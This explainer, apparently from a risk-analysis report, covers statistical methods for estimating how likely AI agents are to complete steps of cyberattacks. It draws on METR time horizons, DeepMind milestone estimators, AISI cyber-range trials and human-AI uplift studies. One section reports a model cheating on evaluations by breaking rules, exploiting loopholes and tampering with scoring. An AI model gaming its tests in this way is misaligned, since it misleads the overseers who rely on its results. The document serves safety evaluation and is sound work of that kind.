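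METR measured the human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, then taking the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, lasting from one second to 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current version has 228 tasks.

### A four-hour step for Claude Mythos Preview

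METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated chart, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. A success probability of 80% is ln 4 = 1.39 logits, and there are log₂(16/3.1) = 2.37 doublings between the two horizons, so each doubling of task length lowers the success probability by 1.39/2.37 = 0.59 logits. A step that takes a person four hours is two doublings shorter than 16 hours, so the model's probability of completing it is σ(2 × 0.59) = 76%.

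The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval, keeping the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Human time for the step | 50% horizon of 8.5 hours | 16 hours | 55 hours |
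|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.2% | 97.1% | 93.1% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 76% | 78% |
| 30 hours | 15% | 37% | 57% |

The four-hour success probability barely changes because four hours is close to the 80% horizon, which the table holds fixed. But that horizon is also uncertain. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Doubling Mythos Preview's 80% horizon to 6 hours 12 minutes, while keeping its 50% horizon at 16 hours, would raise its success probability on the four-hour step from 76% to 88%.

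Small differences in estimated success rates on short steps compound over a chain. Under the three curves, ten independent 15-minute steps would all succeed 92%, 75% or 49% of the time. The curve with the longest 50% horizon, 55 hours, gives the lowest chance. It still has to pass through 80% at about three hours, so it is flatter and gives lower success rates on short tasks.

### Fitted difficulty against human time

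These curves assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI systems. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BRIDGE*. They first estimated difficulty without using human times, by fitting a two-parameter model to results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. They had data for 51% of the model-task pairs. They then regressed the logarithm of human time on the fitted difficulty of METR's tasks. Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in log time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

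An R² of 0.81 is high, but it still allows large errors because METR's tasks range so widely in length. If their times had a standard deviation of four doublings (a factor of 16), the line's typical error would be 1.7 doublings, or a factor of about 3.4. Tasks of one to eight hours differ by at most three doublings, so an error of that size would hide most of the differences between them.

Liu and colleagues' line predicts human time from difficulty, but a risk analyst needs to predict difficulty from human time. Inverting the line gives 0.85 units of difficulty per doubling of time, while regressing difficulty on time gives a slope 0.81 times as large, about 0.69 units per doubling. An analyst who simply inverts the published equation would therefore overestimate the difficulty of long steps and underestimate the difficulty of short ones.

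They also predicted human times that the calibration hadn't used. On SWE-bench Verified, where annotators sorted tasks into four time ranges, the predicted times increased with each range and matched the ranges better than estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded time in which a human first solved the task, with an R² of 0.45.

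The Cybench result comes from few tasks. Liu and colleagues left out those that no model solved, and since the benchmark has 40 tasks, 92.3% must be 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. The R² is also surprisingly low for such accurate predictions. Either the tasks in the test had fairly similar times, or the few inaccurate predictions were far off. Liu and colleagues also predicted each task's human time using AI results on that task, whereas an analyst assessing an untried step has only the human time.

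Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ranked the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they take humans. If a language model's time estimates for attack steps have the same bias, every step will look harder on a success curve than it is.

### Tests of the logistic shape

METR tested its curve by fitting it without one model's attempts at a family of similar tasks, then predicting those attempts, and repeated this for every pair of model and task family. It compared the standard logistic curve with about ten alternatives, including smoothed averages with no fixed formula and curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models had the lowest error on both measures, though most of the others had only slightly higher error. The crossing curves of agents A and B may therefore be mostly an artefact of estimating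 a separate slope for each model.

The test also showed that the logistic curve fits easy tasks poorly. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, so the estimated chance of success on long tasks went down.

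Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with log time. They reanalysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as task time increases. One of their two versions is a full IRT model, in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures, although for most individual systems the improvement was within the margin of error.

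In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. This matters when deciding how finely to divide an attack. If an agent completes 80% of 30-minute steps, an analyst might split one of them into ten 3-minute steps. If the shorter steps are about as hard, the agent still has about an 80% chance of completing each one, and the chain formula gives an 11% chance of completing all ten. The flat stretch mainly affects the fit for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide, so a straight line is probably good enough for a current model on tasks of up to 30 hours. METR has no tasks longer than that to test the fit.

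In both tests, human time was the only information used about the tasks in a hidden family, and it is also all an analyst would have for an untried step. But the tests mostly show which curves predict better than others. Nguyen and Fithian's plots of predicted against observed success rates use the same data as the fit, so they don't check calibration on hidden families.

### Adding up the time of several steps

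The success probability from the logistic curve depends on how an analyst divides the work. With the Mythos Preview curve and a horizon of exactly 16 hours, a four-hour task has a 76% chance of success. If the work is split into four independent one-hour tasks, the chance that all of them succeed is 69%, and with sixteen 15-minute tasks it is 62.5%.

A half-life would remove this inconsistency. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines that idea, under which the chance of success halves with every additional stretch of task time:

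P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

With a constant half-life h of 16 hours, the chance of completing a four-hour task is 84%, the same as the chance of completing four independent one-hour tasks. A constant half-life also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which suggests that success drops off earlier than under a constant half-life. This is weak evidence, since both horizons come from a fitted logistic curve. METR's held-out test included a more flexible version of the half-life model, in which the failure rate can change over the course of a task. That version predicted about as well as the logistic.

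METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that are hard to split into independent parts. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An analyst therefore shouldn't add up the hours of an entire attack and use the total to estimate a single success probability, unless the attack is similarly coherent.

### Tasks of equal length

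Even with the right curve, two steps that take people the same time can have very different chances of success. METR's chart shows this for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits the value of retries. If the mixed third has a 50% chance per try, the agent solves 50% of the group's tasks on a single try and 66% within five. If every task had an independent 50% chance per try, it would solve 97% within five. METR runs each task only about six to eight times, so GPT-5 may have a small chance of success on some of the tasks it always failed, but a handful of retries wouldn't reveal it.

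Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if human time determined the chance of success and runs were independent.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length by fitting an IRT model in which difficulty depends on log time plus a random term for each task. An increase of one standard deviation in that term was equivalent to making the task 4.7 times as long. So a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard for an AI system as an average task of nearly five hours.

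The spread also means that an "80% horizon" can have two meanings. Moss uses "typical" for the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, and "marginal" for the length at which it has that chance on a randomly chosen task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes. A risk analyst who knows only how long a step takes needs the marginal horizon, since the step may be one of the hard ones.

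METR researchers replied that their curve is already closer to the marginal version because they fit it to all tasks of each length. That seems right in principle, so the curve can be right on average despite the spread in difficulty. But the size of that spread is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were far shorter. They suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

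### Whose time, and how well anyone knows it

Many of the human task times are estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR used tasks with both an estimate and a measurement to calculate that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. On the Mythos Preview curve, a fourfold error in task time shifts the predicted success by 1.17 logits, so a step with a true 50% chance of success would get a prediction of 24% or 76%.

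METR's curve already averages over errors of this kind, which makes it flatter than it would be with exact times. If an analyst's time estimates are about as noisy as METR's, the predictions can still be right on average. The curve is too flat if the analyst's estimates are much more accurate than METR's, and too steep if they are much less accurate.

The errors also distort results for long tasks. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which would make horizons too long. METR's attempt to correct for this cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Conversely, Kwa and colleagues thought that using only successful human attempts might make the recorded times of long tasks too short, because people who would have needed longer often gave up.

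The estimate also depends on whose time is used. Kwa and colleagues gave real issues from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The comparison covered only a handful of issues, but if the same ratios held elsewhere, a step that takes a newcomer four hours would take someone who knows the target 13 to 48 minutes. An analyst who interviewed the expert and used the Mythos Preview curve would then enter a success probability of 93% to 97%, instead of the 76% implied by the newcomer's time.

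Attack steps may also be harder than METR's tasks of the same length. Few of those tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake, and their environments rarely change unless the agent acts. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks even after controlling for length. They were also less confident in any one model's horizon, which a fault tree depends on, than in how fast horizons grow, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together.

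### Horizons for hacking

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early attempt to apply the method to attacks, using five benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. A follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), lists the use of a single run per task among the study's limitations.

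Lyptus Research produced a larger study in 2026, with 291 tasks. According to *Import AI 452*, ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so an analyst who used METR's general curve for a hacking step could easily overstate the model's chance of success. The two studies also used different token budgets and estimated times differently, so the gap doesn't reflect skill alone.

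The budget alone can make almost as much difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). With a slope of 0.59 logits per doubling, taken from the Mythos Preview example, the longer horizon adds about one logit, which would raise the probability of success on a 3.1-hour step from 50% to 74%.

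Some of that gain may be due to luck. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the failed tasks, which gave them a second chance without the risk of any success turning into a failure. Re-running the failures at the original 2 million tokens would show how much of the increase came from the extra try. The combined figure may still be the relevant one for an attacker who can use more tokens and try again.

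The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the 80% horizon instead. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses within 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The horizon is one point on the curve, so an analyst also needs the slope to calculate the chance of success on a two-hour step.

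AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months, and later models exceeded both trends. But the suite is now nearly too easy for the newest models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it means they represent an attacker with a small budget. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulations of complete attacks.

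Analysts can use doubling times to project a curve forward to next year's model, but the forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth pattern. Moss fitted four growth patterns to METR's data. All four described past models equally well but gave very different forecasts for future ones.

### When a model cheats

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR normally treats a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives the resulting 50% horizons.

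| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | Four-hour step, at 0.59 logits per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 71% |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | 92% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | over 97% |

The last column again uses the slope from the Mythos Preview example, so it only illustrates the size of the effect. METR considered none of the three horizons robust. Discarding the runs also meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

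None of the three rules is right for every attack step. A model that tampers with the scoring program hasn't shown that it can do the task. But it might have succeeded if it had tried honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its skill. A model that gets into a system by a route the test designers didn't intend has done what an attacker wants. To estimate the probability of a basic event, evaluators would have to read the transcripts and count a cheating run as a success only if the same trick would work against a real target.

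## Trials of complete multi-step attacks

A curve fitted to single tasks gives the chance of completing one task. To check whether multiplying these chances gives the right chance of success for a whole attack, evaluators have to run the whole attack many times and count the successes. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed estimating the chance of overall success from the individual steps when complete successes are too rare to count. Others then compared such estimates with complete runs, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run complete attacks on simulated company networks.

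### Three estimators for rare successes

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, described DeepMind's methods. The simplest is to run the whole task N times and count:

P̂ = successes / N.

Estimating the chance of success from trials of the complete attack gives the right answer on average, but if the true chance is one in a thousand, an evaluator needs about a thousand runs to see one success.

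The milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measure its success rate there, and multiply:

P̂ = P̂(M₁) × P̂(M₂ | M₁) × … × P̂(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

The probability of completing a multi-step attack can also be estimated by measuring the conditional probability of each milestone, instead of reading it off a curve, and multiplying the results by the chain rule. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 5% chance of success, so the chance of completing both is 0.25%. In 100 end-to-end runs, only about five reach the second milestone, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.50 percentage points. With 100 runs at each milestone, the standard error falls to 0.16 points. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues,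 2024) proves that splitting a task this way never increases the variance, provided that every milestone is necessary to complete the task.

For milestones the agent can't pass, DeepMind used a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model proposes N continuations, and software sorts them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. If the expert picks number iⱼ on the list at action j, the estimate is

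P̂ = Π 1/(iⱼ(iⱼ + 1)).

Picking the first proposal multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. The weights add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they form a probability distribution, but nobody measured them from the agent's behaviour.

### Estimates against complete runs

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times, starting the later milestones from the agent's own successful runs. Under strict grading, a complete run needed the right answer at every milestone, in order; under outcome grading, it needed only the right final answer. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

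| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate, with upper limit | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of puzzle files (5) | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Gas volumes (2) | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Sales data (2) | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Linked scripts (3) | 67% (75%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
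| Changing a program twice (2) | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

Under strict grading, the observed rate fell inside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks, and the one exception depends on a single success in 100 runs. Multiplying the conditional rates therefore worked when the evaluators had measured them and every success had to pass through the milestones.

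Under outcome grading, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the observed rates fell outside the interval. Two of these missed by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs, but the gaps for the puzzle files and the gas volumes are far too large to be due to chance. The agents had reached the final answer without following the prescribed milestones. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect a larger bias on complex tasks such as debugging a big codebase. A fault tree has the same weakness if it puts steps under an AND gate when an attacker could skip one or reach the goal another way.

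The expert estimates were much worse and had little relation to the observed rates. The agent succeeded at repeated doubling 96% of the time, yet eight first choices give (1/2)⁸ = 0.4%, which matches the published estimate. Højmark and colleagues explain the error through importance sampling, a technique for studying rare events by making them more common and then correcting for it. The correct weight for an action is the probability that the agent would take it unaided, divided by the probability that the expert would choose it. When nearly every proposal would work, that ratio is close to 1, but DeepMind's formula never gives a weight above 1/2. The test had only three expert-guided runs per task. Højmark and colleagues also left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still too low.

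Both methods therefore underestimated the agents' capabilities, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety decision. The team trusted only end-to-end runs for critical decisions, because they thought none of the other methods could reliably estimate or bound success on realistic tasks. This leaves risk analysts with little evidence when the whole attack is too rare or too dangerous to run.

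### What a failed attempt erases

An attacker may also try many times, and the chance of eventual success then depends on how much progress each failure destroys. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive formulas for the two extremes. Let k milestones each have a small chance p per attempt, and let the attacker have B attempts in total, where one attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of finishing is about

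B pᵏ,

and if the agent keeps all its progress, the chance is about

(Bp)ᵏ / k!.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to one of DeepMind's results. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every milestone, and DeepMind estimated that a complete run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of succeeding. If each milestone had an 8.8% success rate, forty failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent with 100 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of finishing if failures send it back to the start, and a 98% chance if it keeps its progress. Both figures use the exact probabilities, because the approximation for kept progress does not hold for this many attempts. The researchers calculate that DeepMind's results support a risk of at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts if failures send the agent back to the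 start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

Even these limits hold only if no history of earlier attempts can make a milestone easier than it was in the test, and the test can't be used to check that. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden condition, fixed for the whole campaign, determines whether each attempt succeeds. If the condition holds in 10% of campaigns, two milestones each have a 10% success rate when tested separately, but the chance of completing both is also 10% rather than 1%. A software version that makes a target vulnerable at several steps could have this effect.

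### AISI's simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network with a 32-step attack, named "The Last Ones", and an industrial control system with a 7-step attack. AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate range with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial range, the latest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

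Newer models soon finished the corporate range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview. The intervals below are exact binomial intervals calculated from the counts.

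| Model and range | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, corporate | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos checkpoint, corporate | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, corporate | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos checkpoint, industrial | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Ten attempts each are too few to tell these models apart reliably. Even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, there would be a 37% chance of their nine successes on the corporate range splitting six to three or more unevenly. The reported count for GPT-5.5 also changed, from 2 of 10 in an earlier article by The Decoder to 3 of 10 in AISI's post.

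An analyst could enter the 30% directly in a fault tree, but only for an attack under similar conditions, where the attacker already has access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

### From 3 in 10 to 96% per step

If the 32 steps are independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of completing them all implies a success rate per step of

0.3^(1/32) = 96.3%.

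The interval of 7% to 65% for the whole attack corresponds to 92% to 98.7% per step. A success rate of 95% per step gives 19% for the whole attack, and 98% gives 52%. Benchmark curves with calibration errors of several percentage points are therefore too inaccurate for a chain this long.

However, the 96.3% may not describe any real step. A single bottleneck with a 30% chance of success would give the same overall result if the other 31 steps always succeeded. The average number of completed steps helps distinguish the two patterns, assuming the agent takes the steps in order and stops at the first one it can't complete. If every step were equally likely to succeed, Mythos Preview would average 18 steps per run. It averaged 22, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps instead of the expected 12. A bottleneck at step 19 would produce both the 30% success rate and the average of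 22. But seven runs are too few to rule out equally likely steps, because their average has a standard error of more than three steps.

Claude Opus 4.6's results are a similar hint. It averaged 16 steps at the larger budget and finished none of its ten runs. If every step were equally hard, a model with that average would finish 22% of its runs, and it would finish none of ten about 9% of the time. AISI also found that Mythos Preview's first version got stuck in one part of the industrial range, on ordinary IT systems rather than industrial equipment.

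The two patterns lead to different forecasts for a stronger or weaker model. In the next table, the model's ability changes by the same number of logits at every step, and steps with a success probability of 1 stay at 1.

| Change in ability | 32 equal steps | One bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| −2 logits | 0.03% | 5% |
| −1 logit | 4% | 14% |
| None | 30% | 30% |
| +1 logit | 64% | 54% |
| +2 logits | 85% | 76% |

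Recovery from errors also affects how to interpret the 96.3%. In a run of 100 million tokens, an agent can fail at a step, notice, and try something else. If it gets five independent tries at each step, it needs only a 48% chance per try to complete the step 96.3% of the time. An analyst who took the 48% from a single-attempt benchmark and raised it to the 32nd power would estimate the chance of the whole attack succeeding at less than one in ten billion. The gains from larger token budgets fit this explanation, although a larger budget could also help with steps that simply take a lot of work.

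Some early errors, such as crashing a server or locking an account, may reduce an agent's chances of success at several later steps. Success rates measured from clean starting states would then be too high for those steps.

Success rates on AISI's isolated hacking exercises are a poor guide to success on the whole attack. Mythos Preview solved 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises in April. Multiplying that rate across the range's 32 steps gives a 0.004% chance of completing the attack, far below the observed 30%, presumably because most of the steps are easier than an expert exercise. The range is about as hard as four expert exercises in a row, which the model would complete 28% of the time. Using the six longest tasks in AISI's time-horizon suite leads to the opposite error. Mythos Preview always solved them, and a 100% success rate for each step would predict success in every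 run, but even the newer checkpoint finished only six of ten.

### What step-level records would add

To tell which of these explanations is right, an evaluator would need more than averages and counts of complete runs. They would need a record of each run that shows which steps the agent reached, how many times it tried each one, how many tokens it spent on it and what state it left the network in. A bottleneck would appear as one step where most runs end. Recovery would appear as failed tries followed by a success, and lasting damage as lower success rates at later steps in runs with an early mistake.

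Such records could also be used to fit an IRT model, in the form

P(complete step k | reached step k) = σ(θ − bₖ).

Evaluators have to leave out steps that a run never reached, because counting them as failures would make the late steps look much too hard. In the example with a bottleneck at step 19, only three of ten runs get past it, and they complete everything that follows. If the evaluator scored unreached steps as failures, each of the fourteen steps from 19 to 32 would have a success rate of 30%, and multiplying those rates would give about 1 in 20 million. Leaving out unreached steps avoids this error, but each step after 19 then has data from only three runs, and three successes in three runs are compatible with any success rate from 29% to 100%.

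Nobody seems to have published an IRT fit to step-level records from attack ranges. AISI doesn't use its ranges for time horizons either, and explained in May that this was because it had only two.

Evaluators could get more data on late steps by starting agents at those steps, ideally from states that agents had reached in earlier runs. They could also fit response curves to isolated exercises and publish predictions for each step and for the whole attack before testing agents on the range. If the step predictions were accurate but the prediction for the whole attack was not, the error would come from multiplying the step probabilities. If the step predictions were already wrong, the first priority would be to improve the curves.

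### A network without a planned route

This approach needs a list of steps, and AISI's hardest range doesn't have one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, as a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% intervals for the two Astra models' success rates start at 74% and 72%, respectively. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

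We would expect a jump from no successes to only successes if the steps of a long chain all became easier together, as in the table's column for equal steps. The overall results would look the same if the newer models had instead mastered one very hard step.

The test conditions again favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and although the network had automatic protection software, no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker who could get the same model without safeguards could easily afford a few more tries.

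A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal systems without first taking over the outer machines. AISI had built the range with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security design. An analyst working from the intended design could have put "take over an outer machine" under an AND gate and carefully estimated its probability, even though the models didn't need that step.

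## Studies of people working with AI

AISI's agents attacked the simulated networks on their own, but in many risk scenarios a person does the work with help from an AI system. The basic event might be "a novice with a chatbot completes this step". The analyst wants to know the probability of that event and also the uplift, which is how much the chatbot raises the novice's chance of success. A curve fitted to AI results gives neither, because those results come from AI systems working alone.

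### Uplift as the difference between two curves

Suppose a person has one ability when working alone, θ_without, and another when working with a particular AI system, θ_with. On a task of difficulty b, the Rasch model then gives

uplift = σ(θ_with − b) − σ(θ_without − b).

The same gain in ability raises a person's probability of success by very different amounts, depending on how likely they were to succeed without it. The next table shows the effect of a one-logit gain.

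| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points | 2.7 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points | 2.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points | 1.5 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 1.1 |

If p is the chance of success without AI and g is the gain in logits from using it, AI multiplies the chance of success by e^g/(1 + p(e^g − 1)). This ratio approaches e^g when success is rare and 1 when success is nearly certain, so a ratio measured on one task doesn't carry over to a harder one. For example, if AI raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 75%, the ratio is 1.5. Applying that ratio to a step with a 5% baseline gives 7.5%, but the same gain in logits would give about 13.6%.

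The ratios multiply over several steps. If the chance of success on each of three independent steps rises from 50% to 73%, the overall chance of success triples, from 12.5% to 39%. If the chance on each step rises from 5% to 12.5%, the overall chance rises 16-fold, but only to 0.2%.

The formula also assumes that a task has the same difficulty b with and without AI. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and other studies gave reasons to doubt that one scale fits all AI models, and people differ from AI models more than the models differ from each other. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* presents a method for finding test questions on which people and chatbots differ systematically. A chatbot may make a task easy if it mainly requires obscure knowledge, but hardly help with one that requires a steady hand. The gain in logits then varies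 from task to task, so evaluators have to measure it for each kind of task.

### Separate abilities for working alone and with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) fitted a Bayesian IRT model to results from 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. The AI was either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, so the size of the gains matters less than how those gains depend on the person and the task.

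The data probably come from the experiment in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used the same two models and similar subjects. Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU. They paid online workers to answer three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, and added a small bonus for each correct answer. They chose each participant's subject, questions and chatbot at random. About half the participants had to answer each of the nine questions alone before consulting the chatbot.

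In Riedl and Weidmann's fit, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. If AI adds g logits to a person's ability, the uplift formula has a maximum of 2σ(g/2) − 1, reached when the difficulty is halfway between the person's abilities with and without AI. So if g was the same for everyone on every question, it must have been at least 1.2 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

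Riedl and Weidmann's model gives each person a solo ability, θ, and a separate collaborative ability, κ. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that separating the two abilities raised the expected log predictive density by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2. This measure estimates the total log probability that a model would give to responses it hasn't seen, so the increase is evidence that the two abilities differ.

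Five standard errors is strong evidence of a difference, but the improvement is small. If each person answered 12 questions, it averages 0.006 per answer, enough to raise the probability that a typical prediction gives the actual outcome from 60% to 60.4%. With so few answers per person, even a large difference between θ and κ could improve predictions only slightly, so the test doesn't show how much the two abilities differ. It does mean that an analyst can't calculate a person's skill with AI by adding a constant to their solo skill.

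Part of the difference seems to come from how people communicate. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring what others know and think did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Rosas report that AI gave no benefit when this skill was zero, but the interval around their estimate of −0.07 runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which includes a sizeable benefit.

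### Gains on easy and hard questions

With AI, people corrected a wrong solo answer on 17% to 19% of the easiest questions and on 31% to 38% of the hardest. A constant gain in logits can produce this pattern, so it does not show that AI adds more ability on hard questions. With a gain of 1.2 logits, a person's chance of success rises by 13 percentage points from 80%, by 29 from 35%, and by 17 from 10%. Easy questions leave little room for improvement, while on very hard ones even the improved ability is often too low. Attack steps that novices almost never complete alone are in this very hard range, so the same gain in logits adds fewer percentage points there.

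The shape of the curve may also explain why Riedl and Weidmann found the largest boost among people with lower ability. A gain of 1.2 logits adds 28 percentage points for a person who has a 27% chance of answering a question correctly alone, and 17 for a person who has a 73% chance on the same question.

Riedl and Rosas report a more direct test of whether a single number can describe a person's ability with AI. Letting the effect of difficulty vary from person to person lowered the expected log predictive density by 1.7. They calculate that the study had 80% power to detect a departure 16% as large as the main effect. These results support the uplift formula's assumption that a person's collaborative ability shifts the whole curve, at least for multiple-choice questions. But they tested whether difficulty affects people differently, so the average gain in logits could still change with difficulty.

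### A model's own score and its users' success

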